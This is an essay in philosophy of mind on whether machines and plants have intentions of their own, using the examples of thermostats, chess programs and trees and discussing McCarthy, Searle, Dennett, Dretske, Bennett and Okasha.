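# Designed purpose and real intention: thermostats, trees and the dispute over whether machines can have intentions of their own

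## What it means for a machine to have an intention of its own

People often describe machines as wanting things. When the radiators come on, someone might say, "The thermostat wants the room warmer." This remark has two readings. On the first, the thermostat itself has a goal, such as a room at 20 degrees, and switches on the boiler to reach it. On the second, the goal belongs to the engineer who wanted a device that would hold a room at a chosen temperature and the householder who chose 20 degrees. The thermostat does what they arranged for it to do. Its behaviour fits both readings, so watching it cannot distinguish between them.

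Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed over such sentences for half a century. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats, while the philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, dismissed such talk as metaphor. The same choice of readings comes up for chess programs, robots and language models, where it matters more. The general form of the second reading is the designer-intent reading, which holds that a thing that looks purposive only carries out a purpose its maker fixed in it and has none of its own.

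### Intention and intentionality

An intention is a commitment to do something or bring something about, and it guides what its holder does. Someone who intends to catch an early train sets an alarm and packs the night before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention describes three forms of it. A woman may intend in March to repaint her kitchen in May, which is intention for the future. In May she sands the walls with the intention of painting them, and she also sands them intentionally, as opposed to brushing against them by accident. Philosophers disagree about how the three are related. An older version of the entry reports that most recent work treats intending as a mental state and explains the other forms in terms of it, and that followers of Elizabeth Anscombe resist this approach.

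Intentionality is a technical term for the property of being about something, which is much wider than intention in the ordinary sense. In an example from Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987), a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term goes back to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. Beliefs and desires can be about things that don't exist, such as Poseidon or a two-ton diamond.

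Intentions have intentionality, which means they are about something, as an intention to paint the kitchen is about the kitchen. Beliefs, fears, maps and fuel gauges have it too. Speaks (2007) warns in *Intentionality*, an encyclopedia article for students of language, that the similarity of the two words is a persistent source of confusion, and that intentions are examples of intentionality "and nothing more". Writers on machines have not always kept the difference clear. In an early paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett capitalised "Intentionality" to distinguish it from what a person intends to do, but his *Conditions of Personhood* then used "Intentions", also capitalised, for hopes, fears, perceptions and expectations as well as for intentions in the ordinary sense.

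Confusing intentionality with intention matters because much of the literature draws conclusions about intention from arguments about intentionality. Showing that a machine's internal states are about something does not show that the machine intends anything. The needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank, but the gauge intends nothing. Arguing that a machine has no intentions of its own because it has no intentionality of its own is better but still incomplete. If a machine's states are about things only because its makers and users take them that way, then the content of whatever we call its intentions also comes from those people. The conclusion requires the further premise that nobody can own an intention whose content comes from elsewhere, and that premise needs a defence.

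### Three ways to predict a chess program

The most influential tool in the debate is a distinction between three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Dennett introduced it in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess-playing computer. Suppose the human player has carelessly left the queen where the program's bishop can take it.

A person who has read the program can predict the reply from the design stance, that is, by assuming that the machine will work as its designers meant it to. Suppose the program lists the legal moves, follows each one four moves ahead, adds up the value of the pieces left on the board and prints the move with the best total. Working through those instructions by hand shows that the machine will reply with bishop takes queen, as long as nothing breaks. The person needs to know what each part of the computer is for, but not what it is made of. The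 parts can be large or small. One designer may think in terms of routines that generate and test strategies, another in terms of transistors and switches.

The physical stance predicts what a machine will do from the actual state of its hardware and the laws of nature. In principle, someone could trace the electrical energy in a chess computer from the keyboard through every circuit until the printer struck "bishop takes queen" on the paper, though Dennett called this a "pointless and herculean labor." In practice, people take the physical stance when something has gone wrong. They predict that the computer won't respond to a move because it has no power, or that it won't play because there is flood water in its cabinet. Neither of the other stances can predict a breakdown, unless the designers planned one.

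The computer's opponent usually has neither its program nor its wiring diagram, and so treats it as a rational player. The opponent assumes that the computer is trying to win and has the positions of all the pieces, and so expects it to make the best move, which is to capture the queen. This is the intentional stance. It assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is a good one, and the second assumption makes it the riskiest of the three stances. If capturing the queen would allow a forced checkmate six moves later, an opponent who credits the program with perfect foresight will expect it to decline, while someone who knows that it looks only four moves ahead will correctly expect it to take the queen. The first opponent can recover by lowering the estimate of what the program can foresee, much as people do with one another.

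A chess computer's opponent needs the intentional stance, the engineer improving its program needs the design stance, and the repairman needs the physical stance. According to Dennett, the best chess computers were by 1971 already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the only manageable method. He called anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict from the intentional stance an intentional system. Using the term for a computer means only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it works, and Dennett refused to go on to the question of whether the computer really has them.

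This leaves the question of ownership more open than either side tends to admit. A defender of the designer-intent reading can grant that the intentional stance predicts the program well and still reply that the goal in the calculation, winning, is the programmers' goal. But a complete explanation from the design stance does not rule out ascribing a goal to the program either, since a person can move between the two stances without contradiction. People can be described physically too, and nobody concludes from this that they want nothing. Predictive success therefore cannot settle whose goal it is. The usual proposal is that the answer depends on where the goal, or the meaning, came from.

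### Borrowed meaning

Dennett and Haugeland use the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" to illustrate a common view about words and pictures. On this view, the ink marks are about Napoleon only because they have a role in a language whose speakers know about him and wish to communicate about him. Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing has because someone made it or uses it to mean something. Original intentionality, usually attributed to thoughts, is aboutness that does not come from any maker, user or interpreter. Speaks defines it as intentionality that cannot be explained in terms of other intentional phenomena.

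One well-known theory holds that words borrow their aboutness from human intentions in two steps. What an expression means in a community depends on what speakers mean by it when they use it. What a speaker means on an occasion depends on the beliefs the speaker intends to produce in the audience by getting them to recognise that intention. Critics object that people also use language in silent thought, with no audience to influence. Speaks reports wide but not universal agreement that some account of language in terms of mental states must succeed.

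*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) introduces computers through a short series of examples. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people designed for their own use. Suppose we put all its text into a computer and turn its index into a system that answers typed questions. A naive user might take it for a person, but "we would know better". It is still a tool, and its only goal, answering correctly, is an artificial one that comes from us. A chess computer has the less servile goals of beating its opponent and perhaps laying traps. Some of its internal states are about the position on the board, and some of its processes are about possible continuations. Yet it still seems to be a tool whose goals come from us.

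This series changes the subject partway through. The encyclopedia raises a question about meaning, namely what makes its text about Paris, while the chess computer raises one about goals. The verdict on the first is applied to the second without a separate argument. Dennett, who sets out the series in order to resist it, calls it a "persuasive theme" and adds that it is not really an argument. (He goes on to deny that even human beings have original intentionality, using the examples of a vending machine and a robot.) Storing information also differs from having it available for use. Dennett had noted in 1971 that someone who owns an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English possesses the information in it in some sense. That is not the sense in which a chess computer must possess the position in order to choose a move, since the computer, unlike a book, acts on what it stores. This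 difference may not amount to original intentionality, but it is a reason not to assume that the verdict on the encyclopedia also applies to the chess computer.

### The designer-intent reading as an argument

Since the theme persuades so many people, it is worth turning into an argument that someone could test:

1. The maker fixed the machine's purpose.
2. A purpose that a maker fixes in a thing belongs to the maker.
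3. So the machine has no purpose of its own.

Searle's explanation of everyday talk about machines comes close to this. He wrote that people find it natural to say an automatic door "knows" when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". For his main argument against thinking computers, he imagined himself in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols. His answers were indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understood no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality. This argument doesn't depend on who wrote the rules, and it would apply equally if lightning had etched the program into a rock. So a reader could accept either the designer-intent argument or Searle's argument about computers and reject the other.

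The first premise is easy to accept for a thermostat. It is less obvious for a chess program, whose programmers chose the aim of winning and the value of a rook but not the attack it makes on the king's side in a particular game. It is harder still to accept for a language model, whose makers trained it and did not write its rules. Even so, most of the dispute is about the second premise.

The way people repurpose tools supports the premise that a made thing's purpose belongs to its maker. If the owner of an encyclopedia starts using it to press flowers, that is now its purpose, and nothing in the book preserves the old one. But "belongs to" has two meanings. If it means that the purpose came from the maker, the premise is true, but it doesn't follow that the machine has no intention of its own, because something can come from one party and be held by another. A woman whose parents raised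 her to be a doctor may intend at thirty to practise medicine, and that intention is hers. If "belongs to" means that the purpose is the maker's and nobody else's, the conclusion follows, but only because the premise already assumes about every made thing what the argument was supposed to prove about the machine.

A defender will answer that the daughter took up her parents' purpose and could have dropped it, whereas the thermostat did not take up its maker's purpose and could not have dropped it. That seems right, but it means giving up the second premise as a general rule, because the thermostat is now disqualified by what it cannot do rather than by having a maker. Whether another made thing could do this depends on what that thing is like.

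The argument has a smaller weakness, which is that a thing can have a purpose without having intentions. A corkscrew's purpose is to open bottles, but no one supposes that it intends to open them. An argument about what machines are for therefore needs further support to show whether they have intentions, whichever side is making it.

### Three senses of "its own"

The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous, because a purpose can be a thing's own in at least three senses.

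An intention may be a thing's own in the sense that it originated with that thing. The second premise addresses this sense, and the chess program clearly fails the test because its goal of winning came from its programmers. As a general test, though, this is strict, because human purposes also have origins outside the person, in upbringing and biology. Anyone who denies that the goal is the program's own because of where it came from needs to explain why the human case is different.

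An intention may be a machine's own because the machine can depart from what its maker wanted. Its behaviour would have to stay organised around some other goal, so that an observer taking the intentional stance would predict it better by ascribing the new goal than by ascribing the maker's. A thermostat that overheats the house because its switch is stuck does not qualify, since the fault explains what it does. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, an introduction to the idea that minds work like computers, offers a related test for opinions. A book pays no attention to what is printed in it, which is one reason readers credit the author with the opinions. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them against attack and revise them when it met contrary evidence, which would suggest that they were its own. The test extends fairly easily to purposes.

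An intention may also be a machine's own because it serves the machine's own good. When a chess program loses, the programmers may be disappointed, but it is hard to name anything that has gone badly for the program. Haugeland treats a related idea, caring, as a separate objection to machine minds, on which a system could not really mean anything unless its beliefs and goals mattered to it. He was not convinced that this rules machines out, because whether computers are just cold calculators is the point in dispute. Something may also have a good without caring about it. Plants, for example, can thrive or wither but seem not to mind either.

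These senses do not always apply together. A trustee who manages an orphan's money acts for the orphan's good, with intentions that are entirely the trustee's own. A laptop that shuts down before its processor overheats is preserving itself, but an engineer designed it to do so, probably to save the owner a repair bill.

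## The thermostat

Philosophers kept returning to the thermostat because it is so simple. Both sides agree on how it works, so any remaining disagreement must be about what it takes to have a belief or a goal. McCarthy (1979) made it his first example in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, and admitted that he defended ascribing beliefs to it "partly as a provocation" to people who thought such talk sloppy.

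### Three beliefs and one goal

If the householder sets McCarthy's thermostat to 20 degrees, it turns the heat on when the room falls to 19, turns it off at 21, and leaves it as it is in between. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. When it believes that the room is too cold or too hot, it sends a message to the furnace. It has no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language and not to the thermostat's.

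This short list follows a method that McCarthy meant to use for any machine. An observer proposes a scheme, written B(s, p), which pairs each state s of the machine with the sentences p that the machine believes in that state. The observer picks the language, and the machine need not contain any sentences. McCarthy gave criteria for judging the scheme as a whole. The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs and be as consistent as possible. They should change reasonably, so that new ones follow from old ones or come from observation or communication. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and a scheme is better the more behaviour it explains in this way. If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless the observer also ascribes to it a goal that involves lying. Some machines will need beliefs about themselves.

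His last criterion is economy. If two schemes account equally well for what the machine does, the one that ascribes fewer beliefs is better. This rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone, because a scheme without them already accounts for everything the stone does.

The thermostat does reasonably well by these standards. Its beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that suits its goal. The criterion about consequences doesn't apply, because the thermostat does no reasoning. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, even though cars are more complex than thermostats, so complexity is not what matters.

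He also conceded that studying thermostats doesn't require ascribing beliefs to them, since their operation "can be well understood without it". The one advantage he claimed was that the ascribed beliefs stay the same across thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. That is true, but the advantage comes from ignoring the parts, which a description without beliefs can also do. "It turns the heat on below the set temperature and off above it" applies equally well to a thermostat with a bending metal strip and one with an electronic sensor.

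### The stuck valve

Ascribing beliefs becomes more useful when something breaks. In McCarthy's house, separate thermostats controlled the flow of hot water to the upstairs and downstairs, and a third, on the furnace, kept the water hot. One day it was too hot upstairs. The question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither had made a mistake. A controller had tried to turn off the water but failed because a valve was stuck, which took the plumber two visits to fix.

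Ascribing beliefs to the thermostat made it possible to narrow down the fault without opening the equipment. A thermostat with a false belief needs repair, but if its belief is true and it still fails, the fault is probably further along the pipe. Ascribing beliefs also helped McCarthy describe what the system lacked. He had no reason to credit it with knowing that it couldn't stop the water, and it could neither report the failure nor work around it. His household worked around it by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled and then letting both floors warm up together. He wrote that the system was physically capable of doing the same, even if it had neither the knowledge nor the will. A better controller would check whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they hadn't.

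A heating engineer could have made the same diagnosis by asking whether a sensor was misreading or a valve had jammed. So the ascription was convenient, and McCarthy claimed little more for it. He listed six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a computer program even when we have its complete text. For example, we usually can't observe the program's current state directly, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. He said all six come from limits on what people can find out and work out.

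McCarthy wrote that the beliefs and goals we ascribe to a program are likely to be close to the structure its designer had in mind, which makes the program easier to debug. The same is surely true of the thermostat, whose designer must have thought something like "if the room is too cold, call for heat". This strongly supports the designer-intent reading, on which the behaviour expresses the designer's purpose. If the goal we find in the machine matches the designer's plan because the designer built the machine to that plan, we may just be describing the plan.

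### Would the signal have been different?

Beliefs and a goal are not enough for an intention. McCarthy wanted to distinguish a machine's deliberate actions from things that merely happen to it. He proposed a counterfactual definition in which an output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different.

To apply this, we have to know what would have happened in a situation that never arose. McCarthy described the relevant part of the world as a set of separate quantities, then changed one and held the rest fixed. He imagined two ski instructors arguing about why a pupil fell. One says the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, the other blames the placing of his weight, and a film settles the argument. They can agree without imagining a whole alternative world because they share a theory of skiing in which the bend of the knees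 and the placing of the weight vary separately.

For the thermostat, the quantities are the room's temperature and the setting. When the room is at 18 degrees and the setting is 20, the thermostat turns on the heat. If the setting is changed to 16 while the room stays at 18, the heat goes off, because 18 is above the new upper limit of 17. So if the setting counts as the thermostat's intention, turning on the heat was a deliberate action. If the switch had jammed in the "on" position, the heat would have been on at any setting, and under the definition, this correctly counts as something that merely happened.

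This verdict depends on how we describe the device. In the version with three beliefs, the only goal is that the room should be OK, and the figure of 20 degrees is implicit in what counts as OK, so there is no separate quantity to change. McCarthy also considered a version with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and the calculation works for that version. He anticipated this kind of difficulty, writing that a useful concept like deliberate action may "seem to vanish if examined too closely", because it has a definite meaning only within an approximate theory.

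A more serious difficulty is that the definition fits the householder just as well. If she had wanted 16 degrees, she would have turned the dial, and the signal would have been different. If a child knocks the dial to 16 while she still wants 20, the signal follows the dial rather than her wish, so her intention affects the heating only through a state of the machine. But a lamp's brightness also follows the position of its dimmer, whatever anyone in the room wants, and nobody takes that position for an intention. We can't use McCarthy's definition to decide whether the thermostat's setting is an intention, because it only identifies which outputs express an intention once we have agreed that the machine has one.

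His conditions for intention are more demanding. One of the axioms he proposed is roughly that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He was tempted to make this the whole definition but resisted. He also mentioned the philosopher D. M. Armstrong's view that an intention needs something like a feedback device, a commitment to do the thing one way or another. The thermostat has no beliefs about its own actions, so the axiom gives it no intentions. It does have feedback, since it keeps the heat on until the room warms up, but it has only one way of warming the room.

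### Searle's objection and McCarthy's reply

Searle thought the argument went wrong long before it reached intentions. He wrote that the study of the mind starts with facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. In his view, these facts are counterexamples to any theory that denies them. He said he was asserting this, not arguing for it.

Searle argued that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the sense in which our spouses and children have them, then so do the tape recorder and the light switch. In that case "the mind is everywhere", and a science meant to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers can no longer do so. He also insisted that the difference must lie in the things themselves, because otherwise any observer could decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He added that real beliefs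 can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and he thought the thermostat was not even a candidate for having them.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never held that telephones, light switches and calculators believe things. In his view, ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only where it is the best way to express what somebody knows about the system, and where the beliefs satisfy axioms like those in his earlier paper. He thought thermostats sometimes meet these conditions. If you tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace, the child can use what she already understands about people. He compared including so simple a case to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with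 empty sets and single objects, but the system should still cover them.

This answers the charge that McCarthy's view puts mind everywhere, since his criteria exclude some things. But it does not give Searle a difference that lies in the things themselves. Whether we may ascribe a belief now depends on what "someone" knows, and the child with the candle needs to ascribe it while a heating engineer doesn't. The comparison with 0 and 1 also assumes that a thermostat's beliefs and a person's belong on one scale, which Searle denied. Searle's list of anxious and superstitious beliefs is weaker than it looks, because it suggests that a thermostat's beliefs would be very thin, which McCarthy had already said.

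McCarthy had a better answer to the worry about hurricanes. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram. A solver who turns a long coded message into sensible English can be confident of the result, because a second, quite different solution almost never exists. In the same way, a reasonably elaborate robot will admit only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals, and an object that came from neither design nor natural selection will almost never admit an interesting one. (He also complained that the Stanford memo of his 1979 paper was a garbled version, printed from the wrong file. The three-belief thermostat survived into his later drafts.)

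However, the 1979 paper made an exception for very short cryptograms, and a thermostat is like a very short one. "The room is too cold" fits one of its states, but so does "the air in this corner is too cold" or "this strip of metal is too cold". Nothing a simple thermostat does supports one of these over the others. McCarthy's argument is therefore stronger for almost any other machine.

The candle is also a problem for the designer-intent reading, because tracing a machine's states to its maker works much better for its goal than for its mistakes. While the candle burns, the room may be freezing. The householder knows this, and the engineer who designed the device is miles away and has no opinion about the room's temperature. If anything believes that the room is too hot, it must be the thermostat. A defender can reply that nothing believes it and that the engineer's scheme has simply gone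 wrong, but can't attribute the belief to the engineer.

### What sets off the heating, and what arranged it

The designer-intent reading, on which the thermostat's goal is really the engineer's, can be stated more exactly using the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off a process, while a structuring cause arranges things so that the trigger has that effect. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates this with his own thermostat, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. It turns on the heater because someone connected the two some time ago, and that is the structuring cause.

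Ludwig calls the thermostat's internal state when the room is cold C, and its turning on the heater M. The triggering cause brings about C, which causes M. The structuring cause explains why C causes M rather than something else or nothing.

A defender of the designer-intent reading can use this distinction to divide the sentence "The thermostat turned on the heater to warm the room" into two parts. The thermostat's part is to register the cold and close a switch. The words "to warm the room" explain why cold closes a switch connected to a heater, and that explanation depends on people who wanted warm rooms. The defender has a point, because a simple thermostat had no part in arranging its own connections and does nothing to maintain them. If an electrician wired it to the washing machine by mistake, it would start a wash every time the room got cold. The room would stay cold, and nothing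 in the device would register that as a failure.

A structuring cause need not be a person, so the fact that a thermostat has one does not prove that its purpose belongs only to its maker. Dretske's example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer on which moving the mouse moves the cursor. The movement of the mouse is the triggering cause, and the structuring causes are the present conditions of the computer's hardware and programming. We reach a maker only by asking how the computer came to be that way, and we could then ask what made the maker do it. Ludwig points out that a structuring cause is itself the triggering cause of something else, in this case of the thermostat's being connected to the heater.

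A structuring cause can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. The careless electrician, for example, is the structuring cause of the washing machine's coming on in cold weather. To work out a device's purpose from the people who arranged it, we need to know what they wanted, and they may have wanted different things. The engineer may have wanted a cheap product and the electrician may have wanted to finish by five, while the householder wanted a warm room.

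Finally, people have structuring causes too, such as their upbringing, so this version of the designer-intent reading has as much trouble with the human case as the simpler one does. Dretske avoids the problem by holding that learning creates meaning of the learner's own, which the thermostat lacks because it doesn't learn. Ludwig doubts that reasons depend on history at all. Ludwig argues that if you became convinced somebody had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain his actions by his reasons, although he has no past in which anything could have arranged them. A follower of Dretske can reject that intuition, but anyone who shares it should accept that a thing's origin doesn't settle whether it has reasons.

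Ludwig makes another point against Dretske that suggests a better way to disqualify the thermostat. What a belief leads someone to do depends on their other beliefs and desires. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back or begin plotting your downfall. A thermostat's "too cold" state always has the same effect because of how the device works today, whoever made it.

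### One mechanism or many

Dennett's view leaves it unclear whether a thermostat counts as a believer. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) included it among the things on which the intentional stance works, since we can predict that it will turn off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe the room is warm enough. He also argued that anything whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and voluminously is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The stance certainly predicts a thermostat's behaviour reliably, but it is doubtful that it does so voluminously, because there is hardly any behaviour to predict.

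In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett found it instructive to describe a thermostat as wanting the room warmer, but also thought there was something wrong with the description. We can replace "it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees" with "its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70", which covers exactly the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Bennett held that when a single mechanical account covers the same behaviour as an account in terms of goals, we should prefer the mechanical account, and the other is false.

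Under Bennett's unity condition, talk of a goal is justified only when it brings together behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. An animal may hunt by sight, smell or sound, and may run, dig, climb or keep still. In each case, it has evidence that something it can do will get it food, and it does that thing. Without the goal, we would have only a set of separate links between stimuli and movements. A chameleon that catches flies looks like an animal pursuing a goal, but Bennett expected thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they found that a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement controlled the whole performance.

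An adjustable thermostat does no better than one with a fixed setting, because Bennett counted links that differ only in the value of a few quantities as one mechanism, and turning the dial only changes a value. His condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether we know about it, so knowing nothing about the device doesn't justify the child with the candle in talking of beliefs. In this respect Bennett came closer than McCarthy to what Searle had asked for, a difference in the thing itself, although for Bennett it was a difference of degree.

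The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this account, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be trying to catch them. Bennett answered that it depends on what "one way" means. If one kind of stimulus always sets off one kind of movement, he saw no strong reason to credit the creature with a goal. But a creature that makes the same movement in response to many different kinds of evidence does satisfy the condition.

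A more elaborate heating controller than any Bennett discussed could light a boiler, start a heat pump, open the blinds on a sunny window or open a vent to a warm conservatory. With only a room thermometer, it could not choose sensibly between these. Bennett remarked that an animal that always found the right movement from one simple stimulus would be magic. So the controller would also have sensors for sunlight, the temperature of the conservatory and the pressure in the boiler. On a bright morning it would open the blinds, and on a dull afternoon it might open the vent. At night it would light the boiler, or start the heat pump if the boiler had lost pressure.

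The room is cold on all these occasions, but the cold alone doesn't determine what the controller does, and its outputs have nothing mechanical in common. They belong together because each was a way of warming the room in the circumstances. The controller has only four rules, all on one chip. The shared chip is no objection, because Bennett allowed separate mechanisms to share most of their material, but the small number of rules is more of a problem. He welcomed talk of goals where a pattern uses thousands of mechanisms, rejected it where there is only one, and called the cases in between "so-so: permissible but not very good". The controller is probably one of these middle cases, since listing its four rules loses little.

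In *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, McCarthy (1983) planned to start with a simple thermostat and elaborate it until it became hard to describe what we know about it without using mental terms. The improved controller he had imagined after the stuck valve would be a step in that direction, because it would have a second method to try when the first one failed.

Having many mechanisms that serve one goal is still not enough for Bennett, since they might have come together by accident. He imagined a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are all the cities he knows whose government has a ward system. This gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he encounters. If the controller's four methods had ended up in one box by a similar coincidence, we could not explain any of them by saying that it has the goal of a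 warm room. We would have reason to expect a fifth method only if the four were there because they warm rooms.

Evolution can provide such a reason in animals. Bennett added that a designer can provide it just as well, by including the mechanisms so that the creature would pursue the goal. The maker's purpose then supports the claim that the machine has a goal. An engineer chose the four methods for their effect on the room, so someone who has seen the controller use three of them can reasonably predict that it will warm the room somehow when all three are unavailable.

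Bennett did not claim that his conditions were sufficient for having beliefs and desires, and the controller's goal still came from the engineer. But he rejected the idea that the goal must therefore remain the engineer's. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he wrote that the unity condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artifacts. He was also unconvinced by Dennett's thesis that a machine has desires only because of what its owners want it for. He argued that we can have reason to ascribe thoughts and wants to an animal without implying anything about how it came to be that way. The ascription depends on how the animal behaves, and would behave, in different surroundings. The simple thermostat fails by that standard because it has a single mechanism, and it would fail for the same reason if it had grown naturally.

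## The tree

People who work with trees explain a tree's behavior by saying what it wants. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett used trees and houseplants to show how broad his definition of an intentional system is. Trees are also a problem for the designer-intent reading, because a tree looks designed but there is no obvious person whose purpose it could be carrying out.

### Ivy, spruce and apple

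Dennett's first plant example is a potted ivy in the shade. Someone might say that it "wants" to leave the shade, "seeks" the light and "expects" or "hopes" to find some around the corner, and so predict that it will grow toward the light. This works within very narrow limits, so the ivy is a very low-grade intentional system.

Loggers in the Maine woods showed Dennett how useful it can be to talk about trees this way. They called a tree "he", and said that a young spruce wants to spread his limbs but will have to stretch up for his light if you don't let him. Pines, they said, don't like wet feet the way cedars do. Dennett added that a small fire lit beneath an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" it into blossoming, because the tree "thinks" that spring has come. Someone who wants tall timber or has a swamp to plant can act on such remarks without knowing the chemistry that controls growth.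 In Dennett's view, biologists who speak of information travelling from the edge of a tree to its other parts are also using intentional language, though less picturesquely.

He was willing to call a tree a "very degenerate, uninteresting, negligible" intentional system. He thought this wiser than drawing a line above which such descriptions become objectively true, because the proposed lines excluded too much. If a real belief must be one that its holder can put into words or is conscious of having, then many human beliefs aren't real.

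That counts against those two lines, but a better one might exist. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, allows that Dennett may be right that there is no sharp boundary, but points out that there can still be clear cases on either side of a blurred one. His example of a clear mistake is attributing a plan to the *Portia* spider, which stalks its prey by making long detours. The spider seems to scan the ground before setting out and keeps going when the prey is out of sight, so it looks as if it has planned a route. Experiments showed that it follows a rule of thumb, using horizontal lines in its field of view to decide which way to move at each moment. Explaining the detour by a plan would make it harder to understand.

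The ivy's "expectation" may be a similar mistake. Dennett himself recommended ascribing the simplest beliefs and desires that account for what a creature does. "It wants light" already predicts that the ivy will grow towards the brighter side. "It expects light around the corner" would explain more only if the ivy also grew towards corners with no light coming around them.

Even the claim that a tree wants things looks doubtful by the standard Bennett applied to the thermostat, that a goal must bring together behaviour no single mechanism covers. In *Perceiving Plants*, Maher describes an oat seedling that bends towards a light on one side and, if the light moves, eventually bends towards the other side. This is one kind of stimulus producing one kind of movement. A whole plant comes somewhat closer to meeting the standard. Its shoots grow up, its roots grow down, it bends towards light,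 and it flowers at a particular season. These responses have little in common mechanically, but they all help the plant survive and reproduce. So Bennett's condition gives more support to ascribing that broad goal to a tree than to ascribing any of the particular wants the loggers mentioned.

Scientists still disagree about how literally to take this language. Okasha cites Anthony Trewavas, who argues that plants are literally intelligent. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto nature. Biologists have called a tadpole's development, a salmon's journey upstream and the healing of a wound goal-directed, but understanding how one of them works doesn't help us understand the others. They may be alike only in reminding us of a person pursuing an aim.

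### Who designed it?

If the ivy's growth has a purpose, a defender of the designer-intent reading has to say whose purpose it is. It could be God's, or come from natural selection as a kind of designer. Or the ivy might have a purpose even though nobody designed it.

If God designed the ivy, then on the designer-intent reading it turns to the light because its maker arranged it that way, just as the thermostat turns on the heating because its maker arranged that. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, holds that we are justified in inferring an external creator from a machine but not from an organism. People who do believe that God made the ivy generally think he also made human beings for a purpose, and they don't conclude that human beings have no intentions of their own. So if the ivy has none, the explanation can't be just that somebody made it.

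Dennett often wrote as if natural selection were the designer. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) describes how he applied the intentional stance to selection, under the name "Mother Nature", to discover how she had designed living things. Taken literally, this would mean that the ivy's purpose belongs to natural selection. But natural selection is only the process in which some organisms leave more descendants than others because of traits they pass on. It has no plan for the ivy to carry out and, unlike an engineer whose thermostat fails, it cannot be disappointed. So if a purpose belongs to whoever fixed it, the ivy's purpose belongs to nobody.

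The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that design, unlike mere order, requires a designer, and that this follows from the concept of design, whatever we believe about God. If he was right, the tree has order but no design, and Dennett cannot explain minds as products of nature's design without presupposing a mind that did the designing. Dennett needs an account of purpose that doesn't involve a designer.

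### What roots are for

A thing's proper function is what it is for, which depends on why things of its kind were made, kept or selected. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the idea, and Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* sets out the version that applies to living things. In this version, a trait's function is roughly the contribution for which natural selection preserved it.

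Suppose the trees in an ancient forest differed in how much water their roots took up. Trees whose roots took up more water survived droughts more often and left more seedlings, which inherited the trait. After many generations nearly all the trees had it. A tree alive today has its roots because its ancestors' roots took up water, so taking up water is what its roots are for. The process needs no foresight, because earlier roots had already produced the effect that explains today's roots.

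The same history separates what a trait is for from the other things it does. Roots also crack pavements, but no tree has roots because its ancestors' roots cracked pavements. This history also lets us call a rotten root defective when it takes up no water, because taking up water is still what the root is for.

The apple tree warmed by a fire is almost exactly like McCarthy's thermostat warmed by a candle. In both cases somebody supplies heat in the wrong place, and the thing responds as if the conditions were different. We can call the thermostat's response a mistake because it goes against what the engineer designed the device to do. Nobody designed the apple tree, but blossoming at the start of winter is surely a failure too. Proper function explains why, since opening the buds in response to warmth helped the tree's ancestors because warmth usually meant spring, and this time it didn't.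 The tree has failed by a standard that nobody set, which should be impossible if every purpose belongs to a designer.

This is less than the loggers' way of talking suggests, since it doesn't show that anything in the tree is about spring. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day, keeping the light around them roughly constant. The advantage probably lies in something that varies with the light, such as the danger from predators. So the plankton respond to light, but their movement may be for avoiding predators. In the same way, the apple tree responds to warmth and its blossoming is for producing seeds, though we could also say it is for attracting insects or getting pollinated. Okasha notes that picking one link in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

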